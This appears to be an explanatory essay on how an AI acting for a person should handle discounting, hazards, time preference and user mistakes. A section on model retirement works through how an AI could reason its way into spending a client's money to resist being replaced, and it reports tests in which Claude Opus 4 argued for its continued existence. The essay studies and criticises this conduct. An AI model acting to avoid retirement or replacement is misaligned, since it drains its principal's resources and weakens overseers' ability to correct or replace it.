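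In one model, people choose better options more often but not always. The probability that a person picks action a in situation s is proportional to e^(Q(s,a)/λ), where Q is the action's total value and λ measures how random the choices are. If λ is 5 and there are two options, a person will pick the one worth 4.5 units less 29% of the time. An observer who knows λ can calculate how much better one option is than another from how often the person picks each. If people always chose the best option, the observer would learn only which option was best, and could explain any behaviour by supposing that the person valued everything equally.

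But the total value of an action has two parts:

Q(s, a) = f(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the next situation)

Here f is the immediate reward and γ is the *discount factor*, the weight on the next period. (It is 1 for a perfectly patient person, and has nothing to do with γ_R and γ_G.) Behaviour reveals differences in Q, but not how Q divides into present and future. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can give the situations any values v(s) at all and still find exactly one reward function that explains the behaviour:

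f(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × E[v(s′)]

where π(a|s) is how often the person takes the action and s′ is the situation that follows. In a problem with ten situations and three actions in each, there are 30 rewards to find. The choice frequencies supply only 20 independent facts, because the three frequencies in each situation must add up to 1. That leaves ten values free, however long the observer watches.

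Suppose a pianist can spend each summer practising or at the beach, and practice lets her play well at a concert the following summer. She practises half the time, so the two options have equal total value. She may enjoy practising as much as the beach and care nothing about the concert. Or she may enjoy practising 9 units less than the beach, while playing well brings her 10 units, which she weights at 0.9. Or she may enjoy practising 9 units less, while the concert brings her 18 units, which she weights at only 0.5. The table gives the value of practising minus the value of the beach under each explanation.

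| Explanation | Concert next summer | Half a chance that the concert is cancelled | Concert in two summers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoys practice, indifferent to the concert | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Practice −9, concert 10, weight 0.9 | 0 | −4.5 | −0.9 |
| Practice −9, concert 18, weight 0.5 | 0 | −4.5 | −4.5 |

In the original situation, behaviour doesn't distinguish the three pianists. When the concert may not happen, the one who enjoys practising carries on as before and the other two practise less. Observing them in a second environment therefore helps separate present from future rewards. The main positive result in Cao and colleagues is that an observer can recover the rewards up to a constant if two people have the same rewards but face sufficiently different environments or have different discount factors. For example, suppose a second pianist had the same tastes as the first but gave next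 year a weight of 0.5. That pianist would find practising 4 units worse than the beach if both pianists disliked practising (−9 + 0.5 × 10), and as good as the beach if both enjoyed it.

A deadline can also replace a second environment. If rewards stay the same from year to year, the value of the final situation is known and the available actions vary enough, choices made near the end reveal the immediate rewards. For example, after her last concert, the pianist has no reason to practise except enjoyment.

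These results require more knowledge than an observer of a real person usually has. The observer must know the discount factors, and the two environments must differ enough that small errors in the measured frequencies don't become large errors in the rewards. Cao and colleagues also point out that many popular methods rely on the tacit assumption that the person is myopic, or ignores the future. An observer using such a method would conclude from the pianist's original behaviour that she enjoyed practising.

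### Finding the discount factor

The discounted concert is worth 9 units to both the pianist with a weight of 0.9 and the one with a weight of 0.5, so a possible cancellation that halves its value doesn't distinguish them. Postponing the concert for a second year does, because its value falls to 8.1 units for the first pianist and 4.5 for the second.

Economists reached a similar result for *dynamic discrete choice* models, which describe repeated decisions such as whether to retire this year or keep working. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed in 2002 that researchers can infer people's utilities from their choices once they have fixed the discount factor, the distribution of random influences and the utility of one option. To estimate the discount factor as well, they need an *exclusion restriction*, an assumption that something affects the future without affecting the present. The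 date of the pianist's concert meets this condition if it doesn't change how much she enjoys practising.

Magnac and Thesmar stated their restriction in terms of a mixture of present and future values, which is hard to justify from what we know about people. Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord showed in 2020 what follows from the more natural assumption that two *present* utilities are equal. It narrows the discount factor to a finite set of values, but sometimes to more than one. The reason resembles the way an investment can have two internal rates of return. Suppose someone is indifferent to a plan that costs them 72 units now, brings 170 next year and costs 100 the year after. Their discount factor γ must satisfy

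−72 + 170γ − 100γ² = 0

which is true at both 0.8 and 0.9.

Even a single answer wouldn't isolate pure time preference, since a weight of 0.9 could simply mean that the pianist thinks she has a 10% chance of being dead or too ill to play.

### People who change their minds

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) extends the analysis to hyperbolic discounters. It begins with a person deciding whether to join a gym. Joining gives a reward of −1, exercising in the next period gives −16, and the benefit in the period after that is 30. The person weights a reward t periods away by 1/(1 + t).

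- Before joining, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it looks worthwhile.
- At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better.

The person's behaviour depends on how they deal with this conflict. A *resolute* person sticks to the original plan, joins and exercises. A *naive* one joins, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A *sophisticated* one foresees this and never joins. All three have the same tastes and discount function, but the sophisticated person looks like someone who doesn't care about fitness, and the naive person seems to want a membership they don't use.

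Skalse and Abate prove that an observer who knows a person's discount function, and which of the three types the person is, still can't infer their rewards well enough to predict what they would do with a different discount function. This holds, even for exponential discounters, in almost any environment that ends after a limited number of steps and in which actions affect what happens next, provided that the two functions give different weights to a reward one step away. Suppose an observer knows that the pianist gives next summer a weight of 0.5, and sees her practise half the time. She may enjoy practising exactly as much as not practising and not care about the concert, or she may dislike practice, valuing it at −5 units, and value the concert at 10. If her weight rose to 0.9, she would still be indifferent in the first case, but in the second she would prefer practising by 4 units.

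So a program can't simply learn someone's rewards from their impatient choices, replace their discount function with a more patient one and calculate what they would then want. But the theorem shows only that some other reward function fits the behaviour equally well, not that this alternative is plausible or that acting on it would do much harm. It also concerns behaviour in a single environment. Observing behaviour in a second environment, or making a reasonable assumption such as that the pianist doesn't practise for fun, could remove much of the ambiguity.

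### A procedure for separating the parts

Tannira and Bettencourt recommend that researchers vary the growth, volatility and perishability of rewards separately from the hazards, and measure each. Doing this for the lender with the 12% discount rate would take several steps.

A researcher could change the payer, offering the lender the same sums from a government-insured bank instead of the shaky firm. If the lender's discount rate falls from 12% to 8%, the firm's extra risk accounts for 4 points. This measures only the difference between the two payers, so the 8% still includes any doubt that applies to both, such as whether the lender will remember to collect the money. If the lender overweights certainty, the 4 points will exceed the default risk they believe in.

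The lender can be asked how likely they are to survive. If they give themselves a 90% chance of living another ten years, they believe their risk of death, h, is about 1% a year. That belief matters even if it is mistaken, though the lender may not act on it. Offering one payment that lapses if the lender dies and another that goes to their estate can show how much they care about their heirs. At short delays, the discount rates for the two payments differ by v × h, where v is how much the lender values an heir's dollar relative to their own. If h is 1% and the rates differ by half a percentage point, v is ½. Neither the survival question nor the pair of offers reveals whether the fear of a short life adds to the lender's impatience, as in Bommier's model.

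The lender can say how fast they expect their consumption to grow, and their choices between lotteries or about how to divide a budget can provide an estimate of η, the curvature of their utility. This is probably the weakest step, because neither method gives a reliable η for a lifetime's spending. If the lender expects growth of 2% and η could be anything from 1 to 3, the growth term (η times expected growth) is between 2 and 6 percentage points.

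Comparing choices with and without a front-end delay, which postpones both payments equally, shows how much more the lender discounts when the sooner payment is immediate. The difference could come from present bias, the certainty effect or suspicion that the researcher won't pay. Asking the lender to choose again when the sooner payment falls due would help to rule out suspicion, because a researcher who returns with the money is probably honest. Repeating the calculations with no delay, as in Enke and colleagues' mirror tasks, gives a rough estimate of the lender's calculation error.

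**Observing the lender after a change in circumstances** shows how strongly their discount rate responds to one of its parts, while the other steps mostly try to measure the size of each part directly. If a promotion raises the lender's expected growth from 2% to 4% and their rate on the insured deposit rises from 8% to 11%, then η is 1.5, and growth accounted for 3 points before the promotion. This estimate of η comes from the lender's own consumption, so it doesn't depend on lotteries.

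A change in health can test the models of mortality. If a diagnosis raises the lender's hazard of death from 1% to 3%, Yaari's model predicts that their discount rate will rise by 2 percentage points. A rise of 5 or 6 points would favour Bommier's model. But illness also affects income, medical bills and what a person can enjoy, so the researcher would have to measure those too. Such comparisons all assume that the event didn't change ρ. And if someone can borrow freely, their choices might reveal only the market interest rate each time.

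Suppose the lender's hazard of death accounts for between 0.5 and 1.5 points of the 8% that remains with the insured bank, and growth for between 2 and 6. Pure time preference, together with error and any remaining doubts, then accounts for between 0.5 and 5.5 points. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about η. If we could infer from the promotion that η is 1.5, the range would narrow to between 3.5 and 4.5 points. Knowing the lender's hazard of death exactly would narrow the original range by only one point.

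## Whose risks an AI should count

Any observed discount rate is partly a forecast. The lender's 12% included 4 points for the chance that one firm would default, and those 4 points can't be used to value a promise from anyone else. An AI acting for the lender has to work out which risks apply to each plan, and some of the risks it might consider are its own rather than the lender's.

### Forecasts and values

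Unlike a taste, a forecast can be factually wrong. If a 40-year-old believes he has a 3% chance of dying this year and the true figure is 0.3%, he would presumably want an adviser to use the true figure. Forecasts also go out of date, as when a new treatment lowers someone's risk of death without changing their tastes.

These are good reasons to keep hazards out of an AI's goals and have it estimate them for each plan. A designer who wrote a 1% yearly discount into the goals because people might die would be guessing at something the AI could later look up for the person concerned. The guess might also be hard to undo. EulersApprentice points out in *All of EulersApprentice's Comments + Replies* that an AI whose goals favour early results won't make itself more patient, because that would bring it fewer early results. Learning that people now live longer wouldn't lead it to lower the discount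 either, since the discount would no longer depend on how long anyone lives.

A good deal of human discounting comes from the fact that people age and die. Someone might reasonably want an inheritance at 40 rather than at 70, when they will have less energy to enjoy it. A machine that doesn't age and is unlikely to break down could drop this part of the discount if it acted only for itself. An AI acting for a person has to keep it, but as a forecast of that person's aging and risk of death.

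Someone can accept all of this and still hold that discounting is also a basic value. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Against Discount Rates*, rejects that view, although he accepts some discounting for other reasons. He finds it discriminatory to think that clean water for a poor family matters 5% more in 2008 than the same water for a similar family in 2009. A defender of discounting can reply that the rate describes how much a person deciding in 2007 cares about each year, not what either family is worth.

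That disagreement is about ρ. Neither position gives an AI a reason to treat the hazard of death as a value, since even a defender of discounting can agree that a person's chance of surviving is a matter of fact. The philosopher Toby Ord's model of the long-run future separates pure time preference from survival. For each date, it includes the number of people alive, the utility of a representative person, and a discount factor for pure time preference only. Someone who learns that a deadly epidemic is more likely than they thought should revise the number of people, not the discount factor.

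A person can sometimes forecast their own survival better than an AI can. They may have noticed symptoms that no life table includes, so the AI should ask before it relies on one. The AI may also know things about a person's health that the person would rather not know. Most people at risk of Huntington disease choose not to take the genetic test, and an AI with access to a relative's medical records could reveal the result by planning for the person to spend their money sooner.

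### Four hazards

The person's death reduces the value of anything that only they can use, such as a cruise or a pension that stops when they die, but not the value of money they want their daughter to have. Its effect on a project depends on the project's purpose. Death would defeat a plan to learn the piano but not a plan to set up a scholarship.

**Loss of the reward** is a risk for any kind of plan, but the size of the risk depends on where the reward is held. The risk is close to zero for an insured deposit and may be several per cent a year for a loan to a shaky firm. An AI that moves money from one to the other should change this part of the discount on the same day.

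**A catastrophe that kills everyone** counts against every plan, including a bequest, because it would leave no heirs.

A person usually loses nothing when their AI is retired or replaced. If a company withdraws the AI that opened a savings account, the savings are still in the bank. Losing the AI matters when a plan needs continued management and nobody else would provide it.

| Hazard | The person's own spending | A bequest | Work that needs continued management |
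|---|---|---|---|
| The person's death | Counts | Doesn't count | Counts if the work is for the person's own use |
| Loss of the reward | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| A catastrophe for everyone | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| The AI's retirement | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Counts if nobody would take over |

Some events belong in more than one row. If the company that runs the AI also holds the person's uninsured savings, the person would lose both the service and the savings if the company went bankrupt. The AI should count that bankruptcy once, as a loss of the reward.

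### A 65-year-old's dollar

Suppose a retired teacher of 65 has a hazard of death of 1.3% a year, roughly the American average at that age. The hazard of a catastrophe for everyone is 0.1%. An AI service manages her money, which is in an insured account, and the hazard that the company will withdraw the service is 20% a year. Leaving aside interest, growth and pure time preference, a dollar that reaches her in ten years has the weight

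e^(−(0.013 + 0.001) × 10) = e^(−0.14) = 0.87

If the dollar will go to her daughter, and she values it there as much as in her own pocket, only the catastrophe counts:

e^(−0.001 × 10) = e^(−0.01) = 0.99

An AI that used its own hazard would get

e^(−0.2 × 10) = e^(−2) = 0.14

The difference is large enough to seriously harm her finances. Offered $2,000 now or $10,000 in ten years, the AI would take the $2,000 because it would value the later payment at only $1,353. With the right hazards, the later payment is worth $8,694 if she spends it herself and $9,900 if it goes to her daughter.

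All three figures assume constant hazards, but the teacher's hazard of death will rise as she ages. If it starts at 1.3% and grows by 8% a year, about as fast as American men's does, her own dollar has a weight of 0.81 instead of 0.87. A hazard of 20% a year gives an 18% chance of withdrawal within a year, because the service can be withdrawn only while it is still running. With a 20% chance each year, the last figure would be 0.11.

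### Counting the same risk twice

An AI can also use the right hazard but count it twice. Suppose the teacher's past choices reveal a discount rate of 5%, and 1.3 points of that reflect the chance that she will die before a benefit arrives. If an AI learns the 5% from her choices, then uses a forecast of her lifespan to multiply each future benefit by her chance of being alive to enjoy it, it will discount at 6.3%.

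At 5%, a payment of $10,000 in ten years is worth $6,065 to her. At 6.3% it is worth $5,326, so the AI would sell it for $5,500 and she would regret the sale. The error grows as the AI models more risks. If an AI copied the lender's 12% and then separately allowed for default (4 points), death (1 point) and growth (3 points), it would discount at 20%.

To avoid this, the AI has to take out the old forecast before it puts in a new one:

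rate for a plan = observed rate − hazards behind the observed choices + hazards that apply to the plan

An AI should subtract the hazards the person acted on, even if the person was wrong about them. Suppose the teacher had acted as though her hazard of death were only 0.7% and had never thought about catastrophes. Then 4.3 points of her 5% discount rate would come from other things. The right rate for her own spending, which either death or a catastrophe could prevent, would be 5.7%. For a bequest, which only a catastrophe could prevent, it would be 4.4%.

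The formula is hard to use because the hazards behind a person's choices are hard to observe. An AI trained to imitate people's decisions may also have absorbed their discounting without anyone specifying a rate. Its designers might then add a mortality forecast, not knowing that the imitated preferences already include the risk of death. A simple precaution is to test the AI with payments that go to a person's estate. If the risk was counted twice, the AI will still discount these payments more than the person would, even after the risk is removed from the forecast.

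### How long a model stays in service

The 20% hazard in the example is for a whole service, and individual models last much less time. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists seven recently retired models, which the company withdrew 12 to 25 months after the dates in their names, with an average of 15 months. That average implies a constant hazard of 80% a year. An AI that applied this hazard to the teacher's money would give a dollar in ten years a weight of 0.0003.

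A constant hazard describes these retirements poorly because they happen on a schedule. Anthropic says it will not retire Claude Fable 5.2 before November 9, 2027, and promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring any publicly released model. OpenAI gives six months' notice for generally available models, unless a safety or legal problem requires faster action, but warns that it may withdraw preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. It will shut down GPT-5 on December 11, 2026, sixteen months after the date in the model's name.

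Both companies recommend a replacement for each model they withdraw, such as GPT-6.1 Sol for GPT-5. At Anthropic's recent pace, a ten-year plan would run through about eight models, but the person needn't notice most of the changes. Even a retired model may still be available somewhere. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT in March 2026, four months after its release, but developers could keep using it through OpenAI's API. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that the company retired that model in January 2026 but kept it available to paying subscribers.

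Replacing an AI model can still disrupt a person's work. After OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move important work, according to its announcement of the final withdrawal (OpenAI, 2026). If each of eight changes of model lost 1% of a plan's value through mislaid information or new errors, the plan would keep 92% of its value after ten years. But the newer model may also do the job better, and that would be an odd reason for an AI to discount the person's future.

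### When nobody would take over

Suppose the teacher also owns two rental flats. Her AI answers tenants, arranges repairs and prepares tax returns, and she hopes to receive $100,000 from the business in ten years. If the company withdraws the AI and nobody else can run the business, she will get nothing, so the AI's hazard of being withdrawn is also a risk to her.

If the AI's hazard is a, and q is the chance that the work will lapse when the AI goes, then the hazard to the business is a × q. The AI should add this to the teacher's own 1.4%.

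| Chance that the work lapses (q) | Added hazard per year | Weight on a dollar in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.87 |
| 5% | 1 point | 0.79 |
| 100% | 20 points | 0.12 |

An AI can use this figure to choose between plans without doing anything to prolong its own service. If q is 100%, it should probably advise the teacher to sell the flats and put the money in an account that needs no management. A q of 100% would be fair for an AI that kept all the tenants' details in a form nobody else could read. An AI could lower q by keeping records that another system or a human agent could follow.

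### A reason to resist replacement

An AI that treats its own retirement as the teacher's loss could instead try to make that retirement less likely. If it assumes q is 100%, when a successor would in fact take over without any trouble, it values the $100,000 at $11,765 today. Halving its own hazard from 20% to 10% would raise that value to $31,982. By its own calculation, it would serve the teacher well by spending $20,000 of her money on making itself harder to withdraw. She would gain nothing, because her true weight on the payment is 0.87 whichever system collects the rent.

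Some models do act to avoid replacement. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) describes fictional tests in which Claude Opus 4 faced being taken offline and replaced. The model argued for its continued existence, especially when its replacement wouldn't share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when the test left it no ethical options, it behaved in ways that Anthropic found concerning.

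Discounting may have had nothing to do with this, since a model could learn to plead for its life from stories about machines that do so. But the greater resistance to a successor with different values is what we would expect from a system that treats such a successor as the end of its task. A successor with the same values would continue the task, so q would be low and there would be less to protect.

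Correct accounting weakens the AI's motive to resist retirement but doesn't remove it. With q at 5%, the AI would value the teacher's payment at $78,663. Halving its own hazard would add about $4,000, so it would still have a reason to stay in service. Making the handover completely reliable would add more than $8,000, so an AI that cared only about her interests should work on that first. Its retirement would then no longer reduce the payment's value to her. Since no handover is perfectly reliable, and an AI may overestimate how badly others would do its job, its designers shouldn't rely on arithmetic alone to stop it from resisting. They would do better to rule out resistance separately and let the AI report the risk to the teacher, who can decide whether to find another provider.

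### Discount factors as chances of ending

The habit of equating an agent's end with the end of all value is built into a common way of training software. In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards, and a discount factor γ reduces the weight on each reward for every step of delay. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, interpret γ as the chance that the process continues for another step. With a constant hazard λ per step,

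γ = e^(−λ)

and the chance of reaching step t is γ^t. A program with a γ of 0.9 that expects rewards of 10 now, 10 after one step and 10 after two steps values them at 10 + 9 + 8.1 = 27.1. A program that doesn't discount, but has a 10% chance of being cut off before each later step, expects the same total. Fedus and colleagues show that this equivalence holds for every strategy the program might follow, so training with a discount factor can prepare it for a dangerous environment even if nothing ever goes wrong in training.

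"Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons" deals mainly with hazards whose rate the program doesn't know, which lead to hyperbolic discounting as in Sozou's model. The paper's program learned the value of its actions under many discount factors at once, then combined the results to approximate a hyperbola. Learning about several horizons also often improved Rainbow, a strong game-playing system, whether or not the system discounted hyperbolically. This practical benefit has no bearing on how anyone ought to discount.

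The interpretation assumes that nothing of value happens after the process ends and that the program can't affect λ. Both assumptions can fail for an AI acting for a person. The first holds for a video game, but the teacher's savings outlast the AI. The second matters because an AI has a motive to resist being withdrawn when it represents its own ending as an event that it can make more or less likely. A fixed γ of 0.82, equivalent to the 20% hazard, would make the AI far too impatient with her money, but it would give the AI no reason to resist, because the factor would be 0.82 whatever it did.

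Engineers also choose γ for reasons unrelated to hazards. A value below 1 keeps sums of rewards finite and helps to stabilise learning, and many engineers try several values and keep whichever works best. Converting a discount factor per step into a rate per year also requires knowing how long a step lasts. With γ at 0.99, a reward loses half its weight after 69 steps, which is about a minute if each step lasts a second and more than two months if each lasts a day. A γ chosen for training therefore does not show how patient the AI is, let alone how patient its principal is.

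### Goals with different discount rates

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, considers an AI that serves several goals, or several people, with different discount factors. Pitis proves that the values of these goals cannot be consistently added up into one reward for training the AI if that reward is *Markovian*, meaning that it depends only on the current situation and action and ignores how the AI got there.

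An example with one person shows the problem. Someone gets 0.5 units of value from a day of play and 0.3 from a day of work. They discount play by a factor of 0.5 a day, because they mostly care about having fun today, and work by a factor of 0.9. The total value of each plan today is:

| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
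| Play today and tomorrow, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play for exactly one day. But tomorrow the person will face the same four plans with the same values, so they will again choose to play for exactly one day. They end up playing every day, which is the worst plan in the table.

The general proof takes only a few steps. Pitis assumes that each goal, and the combination of them, obeys expected utility theory and doesn't lead to changes of mind. If every goal is indifferent between two plans, the combination must be too, and no goal can be irrelevant. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the combined value must then be a weighted sum, w₁V₁ + w₂V₂. Each goal's value is its immediate reward R plus its discounted future value V′. If the combination has the same form, with its own reward R and discount factor γ, then

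w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + w₁γ₁V₁′ + w₂γ₂V₂′ = R + γ(w₁V₁′ + w₂V₂′)

The immediate reward R can't vary with what happens later, so the equation holds for every possible future only if γ₁ and γ₂ both equal γ. Goals with different discount factors therefore can't share an ordinary reward function.

Pitis's solution is for the AI to multiply the weight on each goal by that goal's discount factor after each day. In the example, both weights start at 1, and after the first day they become 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is worth 2.70, and playing for one more day first is worth 2.68, so the AI goes to work as planned. It needs to store only one extra number for each goal.

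This keeps the AI consistent by giving the first day's preferences control over every later day. People change, and few would want an AI to enforce for decades what they wanted on the day they installed it. Pitis therefore suggests slowly shifting the old weights towards the person's current ones. In one simulation, the person gradually comes to value an occasional day of play. With a slow shift, the AI plays once, works for 50 days and then plays every tenth day. Judged by the first day's preferences, this plan still scores 3.198 out of a possible 3.200, because those preferences give little weight to what happens after 50 days.

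Whether the theorem applies to a real household depends on why its members discount differently. Pitis mentions a robot that serves a married couple, Alice and Bob. Suppose Alice has a 5% yearly hazard of death, Bob has a 1% hazard, and neither has any pure time preference. The robot can arrange for one of them to receive something in twenty years, worth 10 units to Alice or 6 to Bob. Weighted by their chances of surviving, these are worth 3.7 and 4.9 today, so the robot picks Bob. If both are alive in twenty years, Alice would have been the better choice.

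This problem comes from treating hazards as discount factors, though it resembles the one Pitis describes. If the robot keeps track of who is alive, it can plan to deliver to Alice if she has survived and to Bob if only he has. That plan is worth 6.8 units today, more than either fixed choice, and the robot will have no reason to change it. Alice and Bob now have the same discount factor, 1, and Pitis notes that an ordinary reward function works when discount factors are equal.

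Harsanyi's theorem also requires the robot to use one set of probabilities for everybody. Pitis thinks it may be justifiable to use the AI's own probabilities, and notes that a bargain based on people's separate beliefs can leave them worse off when the AI is better informed. This is another reason to treat hazards as forecasts, at least where the AI knows more. But forecasts can remove only the differences in discounting that come from facts. If Alice is more impatient than Bob, their discount factors will still differ after the robot has accounted for every risk, and it will need a memory to serve them both consistently.

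## Whether an AI should copy a person's impatience and mistakes

An AI can replace the risks behind a person's past choices with forecasts for the current plan, but part of the observed discount rate will remain. For the lender to a shaky firm, the remainder is 3 percentage points for growth and 4 that mix pure time preference with error. Some of this remainder is taste, and some may be a mistake the lender would be glad to have pointed out. Mistaken beliefs about survival raise a similar problem, because the person has the facts wrong but may not want an AI to overrule them.

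### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists distinguish two ways to represent people. A *delegate* does what constituents want, while a *trustee* does what it judges to be good for them. Edmund Burke defended the trustee's role in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a representative who sacrificed his judgment to their opinion would betray them. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies the distinction to AI. An AI acting as a pure delegate would copy everything about the lender, including impatience and bad arithmetic, while one acting as a trustee would drop whatever it thought was bad for the lender.

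The researchers had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 fictional Americans, then asked GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku to vote on policies for each of them. As delegates, the models predicted the person's vote. As trustees, they scored from 0 to 100 how well off the person would be in each of the next six five-year periods, after a yes vote and after a no vote. A formula multiplied each score by a factor α for every period of delay and picked the option with the higher total. In a simpler version, the models gave one short-term and one long-term score.

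On fifteen contested topics, trustees that gave most weight to the long term moved towards the model's default, which is the answer it gave when it had no voter to represent. Claude Sonnet's votes matched its default for 57% of voters when it was a delegate and 72% when it was a trustee. For GPT-4o, the figures were 63% and 83%. Average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. On five topics where experts largely agree, trustees moved towards the experts' view. For example, support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. The shifts were largest for Republican and low-income voters.

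Fulay and colleagues conclude that trustees make better-informed decisions when experts agree, but that trustees risk paternalism and bias when they don't. But the expert position was also every model's default, so a drift towards the default could explain both results. The voters were fictional, so nobody could check whether the trustees had judged the voters' interests correctly.

A trustee also needs a discount rate, because someone has to choose α. Over a five-year period, the lender's 12% a year corresponds to an α of 0.55, and 4% a year to 0.82. Suppose a policy would make the lender 15 points worse off for one period, then 6 points better off in each of the next five. The later gains are worth 6.9 points at 12% and 17.1 points at 4%, so the trustee votes against the policy at 12% and for it at 4%. Making an AI a trustee therefore doesn't settle which parts of the lender's rate it should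 keep.

### Tastes and arithmetic

An AI has the strongest reason to copy the discounting that comes from diminishing marginal utility, because it reflects how much a person benefits from extra money. Expected growth adds 10 percentage points to the trainee surgeon's annual discount rate, so a dollar in ten years will be worth only 37% as much to the surgeon as a dollar now. An AI that ignored this would make the surgeon scrimp during training to have more money later as a well-paid specialist.

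The AI should account for η even if estimates of it are unreliable, because leaving it out amounts to setting it to zero, which is almost certainly wrong. Instead of relying on those estimates, the AI could ask what an extra $1,000 would pay for now and what it would pay for after the surgeon qualifies. g is a forecast, so the AI shouldn't copy the surgeon's value if it knows more about surgeons' salaries than the surgeon does.

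One reason to copy pure time preference is that nobody can point to a factual mistake in it. At a ρ of 4%, $1,000 in ten years is worth $670 today. If the lender's 4 points are all pure time preference, and we ignore the other parts of the rate, an AI that dropped those points would refuse any offer between $670 and $1,000 today for that payment, even though the lender would have accepted it.

Apart from the philosophical argument that nearness is arbitrary, there is a practical reason for an AI not to copy a person's pure time preference, ρ. Inertia partly limits what people do out of impatience. Few get round to borrowing against a pension, for example, but an AI could look for a way to do it every day. An AI with no time preference, however, could be just as persistent in postponing the person's pleasures. This persistence is a reason for the AI to check with the person before large or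 irreversible decisions, whichever rate it uses.

The AI can also show people what their rate implies. Someone who accepts 4% for waiting a year may object on learning that, at this rate, their well-being in thirty years counts for less than a third as much as their well-being today. The AI has a good reason to use the rate if they still endorse it, but if they don't, their earlier choices were poor evidence of what they wanted.

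An AI has the least reason to copy calculation errors. In the earlier example, a person whose true rate was 5% valued $100 due in a month at $87.71, when it was worth $99.58 to them. People make such a choice occasionally, but an AI that copied the error could sell a payment at that price every month, which would cost the person more than $140 a year.

The best argument for copying apparent errors is that some of them aren't errors. A person who seems to ask for too much money to wait may distrust the payer or think a small sum isn't worth the trouble. The AI can test this by showing the person the calculation and asking again. It should probably do so before recommending anything, because people who are unsure may defer to the recommendation. Some of Enke and Graeber's participants may have done this when they heard what economists recommended.

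### Which self gives the instructions

A person with present bias holds both views at different times. Reddinger's workers, for example, put off tedious tasks they had planned to do sooner. An AI that follows the latest instruction will usually act on the impatient view, because the person gives that instruction when the temptation is close.

Michael Schrage of MIT builds on Thomas Schelling's 1978 idea that a person's present and future selves play a strategic game against each other. In *Whose Ally Is 'Your' Agent?*, he argues that an AI agent joins this game whenever it acts. By default, it sides with whichever self wrote the prompt. A person can instead write a charter that sets out the agent's purpose, its limits and when it should raise a conflict. No self is automatically in charge. The charter has authority because the person wrote it after reflection, away from temptation, and agreed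 to be judged by the results.

In Schrage's example, a chief financial officer tells an agent to flag any supplier contract whose renewal price rises by more than 5%. At 11pm, the officer tells it to push one through. The agent records that the renewal exceeds the threshold and that the officer has asked for an override, then raises the conflict for a decision. For the most consequential conflicts, Schrage would have the agent finish the work but withhold it until the person revises an assumption, a constraint, a trade-off or the test of success.

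The proposal is untested, and Schrage acknowledges that it uses the vocabulary of game theory without the mathematics. Recording a conflict also doesn't resolve it, because waiting can amount to refusing, as when the contract expires at midnight and the agent waits until morning.

Requiring distance from temptation also assumes that the present-biased self is wrong. That assumption is right when only the date has changed, but people also change their minds for good reasons. In the Nigerian study that Callender cites, many reversals followed an unexpected loss of income. Some immediate pleasures are also worth having, and someone who always kept to last week's plan would never accept an invitation for this evening. The agent should therefore ask what has changed, and give the earlier plan priority only where the person has agreed in advance to a delay or a limit.

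### A client who expects to die young

Suppose a 28-year-old man thinks he has a 50% chance of living to 65. The figure in American life tables is about 80%. He asks an AI to divide a $10,000 bonus between spending now and saving for retirement at 65. For simplicity, he has no other money on either date and an η of 1. His ρ is 1.9% a year, which halves the weight of utility 37 years away.

If p is his chance of reaching 65 and d is the weight left by pure time preference, he wants to maximise

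ln(spending now) + p × d × ln(spending at 65)

The best share to save is pd/(1 + pd), whatever the interest rate.

| The AI uses | p | d | Amount saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| His belief and his time preference | 0.5 | 0.5 | $2,000 |
| The life table and his time preference | 0.8 | 0.5 | $2,857 |
| The life table and no time preference | 0.8 | 1 | $4,444 |

Correcting his belief about his life expectancy adds $857, and removing his time preference adds another $1,587. An AI that recommended $4,444 and said it was only correcting that belief would mislead him, because most of the change would come from replacing his tastes.

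One reason to plan on his belief is that it is his money. Another is that he may have information the table leaves out, such as a family history of heart disease. But if he has no such information, the AI would be using a number known to be wrong, and he would have good grounds to complain at 65.

If the AI planned from the life table without telling him, it would probably give him a better plan. But it would also ignore anything he knows about his own health, and he would wrongly think the AI had followed his view of the future.

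The best course is for the AI to tell him the 80% figure, ask whether he has reason to expect a shorter life, and show him both $2,000 and $2,857. If he accepts the 80% but still wants to save only $2,000, fear of an early death was probably not what kept him from saving more, and the AI should stop pressing the point.

Before asking him, the AI should check that he wants to see the figures, since he may not want to discuss his death. The figures may not change his answer, since the mortality statistics that Heimer and colleagues showed people didn't change theirs. If the AI can't reach him, it could put the disputed $857 in an account he can draw on at any time, because he couldn't get the money back if the AI spent it.

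People seem to want this arrangement. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of 289 people in the United States, many respondents were happy for an AI to do much of a task as long as they kept oversight, approval or the final decision. Their approval is useful only if they read what they approve. Schrage describes an executive who approves seventeen of an agent's recommendations after midnight. An AI that asks about everything will get approvals like these, so it should save its questions for choices where the answer matters.

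Human advisers work under similar rules. An American investment adviser has a fiduciary duty to act in the client's best interest, which requires a reasonable understanding of the client's objectives. The client usually makes the final decision or gives the adviser discretion within agreed limits. An adviser who sees that a plan assumes the wrong life expectancy should tell the client, but can't move the client's money without permission.

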